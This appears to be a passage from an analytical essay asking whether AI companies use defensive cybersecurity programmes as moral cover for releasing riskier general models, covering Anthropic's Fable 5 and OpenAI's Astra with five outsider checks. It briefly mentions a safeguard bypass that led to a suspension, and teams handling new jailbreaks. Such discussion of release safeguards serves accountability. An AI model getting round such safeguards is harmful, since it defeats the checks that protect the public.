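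Attempts to repeat the experiments have mostly failed. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, reran the job experiment with 932 people and found almost no effect for race and the opposite of licensing for sex. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, repeated randomly selected studies from the literature online with larger samples. Of the 25 findings, 73% had originally shown licensing, but only 8% did when repeated. In 20%, people who had done something good then behaved better, and the other 72% showed no clear effect.

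Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, offer an explanation for the failures. They combined 115 experiments and found that people showed licensing when somebody was watching, with an effect of about 0.51 after correcting for publication bias. When nobody was watching, the effect disappeared. Online experiments usually have no observer, so they may miss it. If this is right, people relax because they have earned a good reputation with others, not because they feel better about themselves. But the experiments differed in other ways too, so observation may not be the cause.

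There is less direct evidence about companies. *License to Ill*, a 2013 paper by Ormiston and Wong, studied 49 American companies from the 2002 Fortune 500. According to Nealon, who described the study for the University of California, companies that had done more for their employees, communities and the environment were later more likely to harm them. There was roughly one harmful action for every five good ones, and the pattern was stronger when the chief executive tried to appear moral. Nealon gives the example of BP, whose chief executive praised its safety record two years before the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people. *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct*, a review of the research, adds the examples of Volkswagen and Enron, which both had reputations for good works before their scandals.

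These memorable cases are not a random sample, and many companies with good reputations never have such a scandal. Ormiston and Wong also limited their 49 companies to those whose chief executives had received a fair amount of press coverage. A large, active company may do more good and more harm than a quiet one because it does more of everything. A company might also start good works because it expects trouble, so the study can't show that the good deeds caused the harmful ones.

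So there is little reason to assume that Project Glasswing made Anthropic careless, or that Daybreak made OpenAI careless. A release decision also involves committees, tests and a lot of money, unlike an experiment in which one person answers questions for a few minutes. If a company releases something risky after a success, competition and the hope of profit are simpler explanations.

The research may be more useful for thinking about the company's audience. Xiao, Li and colleagues distinguish moral credits from moral credentials. With credits, a good deed makes up for a bad one that still looks bad, which is close to offsetting. Credentials change how people interpret an ambiguous action, so that it no longer looks bad. A reputation for defending hospitals could work like a credential if it led people to see an ambiguous release as responsible without examining it. The reputation would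 then be cover, and this could happen even if everyone at the company was as careful as before.

### Questions an outsider can check

Outsiders can't see a company's motives, but they can compare its argument with dates, product rules and published results. Five questions are useful:

1. *Would the defensive product exist without the other release?* If defenders were already using it before the other model went on sale, it did not need that release to exist. The company could still argue that it needs the money, and should then show where the defensive product's funding comes from.
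2. *Is its benefit measured?* The number of flaws that users have patched is better evidence than the number found, and an estimate of attacks prevented would be better still. The company should also say what defenders could have achieved with the tools they already had.
3. *Does the claimed benefit come from the product being defended?* The simplest check is whether an ordinary customer can use that product to do what the company describes.
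4. *Was a safer route considered?* A company can list the alternatives that it rejected, such as a later date, a smaller group of users or a scanning service, and say what people would have lost under each.
5. *Would the company withdraw the risky product if the benefit failed to appear?* Nobody can check a future decision, but a company can announce in advance what result it expects, by when, and what it will do otherwise. If it would keep selling the product regardless, then the benefit is not its real reason for the release.

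If the answers are poor, the defensive product does little to justify the release. A general model may still be worth releasing because it helps people write software or do research.

Outsiders can't check everything, because companies withhold details of unpatched flaws, for good reason, and choose which of their tests to publish. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that what struck him most about Mythos Preview was how much everyone relied on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public". An independent reviewer with access to the unpublished evidence could answer these questions much better than a journalist.

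### Anthropic's release of Fable 5

Project Glasswing clearly didn't need the release of Fable 5, because its partners were already using Mythos Preview.

Anthropic measured some of the programme's benefits, including how many of the reported flaws maintainers had patched by late May. But it did not estimate how many attacks the patches would prevent, or how much safer they made the release of Fable 5.

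Fable 5 itself provided little of the defensive benefit because it passed security requests to an older model. Its own benefits were mostly commercial.

Anthropic does fairly well on safer routes. It tried a restricted release first, and it blocked Fable 5's most dangerous functions when it widened access. It could also have explained why it didn't wait for maintainers to fix more of the flaws.

Anthropic did not promise to withdraw Fable 5 if the repairs stalled, but repairs weren't its main reason for the release. Dianne Na Penn, one of its heads of product, told Fortune that the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in the safeguards (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026). A fairer question is whether Anthropic would withdraw the model if the safeguards failed. The events of June don't settle this. Anthropic suspended the model because of a government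 order, while arguing that the bypass that prompted it added little risk. It then trained a better classifier.

Most of the argument in the June announcement was about safeguards and would stand without Project Glasswing. Anthropic was not using the programme as cover, although it gave little detail about what the public would gain. Its August statement about "a window of time" relied much more on the repairs, and readers could easily have credited Fable 5 with work done using another model.

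### OpenAI's release of Astra

GPT-5.6-Cyber did not depend on Astra's release, because it came out first and OpenAI had built it on an earlier general model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of the model's benefits are public. It found two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and The Next Web reports that Google has fixed them and that they have a public identifier, so anyone can confirm the repair. Outsiders can't check the more than 400 flaws in an operating system kernel this way, because OpenAI hasn't named the system. The completion rate OpenAI published measures how often the model agrees to help, not how many attacks it prevents.

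None of these benefits came from Astra. Astra did find software flaws during testing, including the two in Chrome's engine that OpenAI was reporting to the maintainers. That is a defensive benefit, but OpenAI obtained it before anyone outside could buy the model, so it is a stronger reason to build and test Astra in secure conditions than to sell it.

OpenAI delayed Astra and at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers, which was safer than an unrestricted release. But its framework requires the company to judge only whether the safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough, not whether a longer delay or a narrower release would have kept most of the benefits with less risk.

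OpenAI promised a round-the-clock team to investigate new jailbreaks, and it could restrict access to Astra quickly because it runs the model on its own servers. These plans deal with evidence of harm, but OpenAI did not say what it would do if defenders gained little from Astra. Under its framework, that would not be a reason to withdraw the model.

OpenAI's formal argument does not depend on GPT-5.6-Cyber, so the company did not use that model as cover for Astra. Others could still do so by quoting OpenAI's "central pillar" remark about helping defenders as a reason for Astra's general release.
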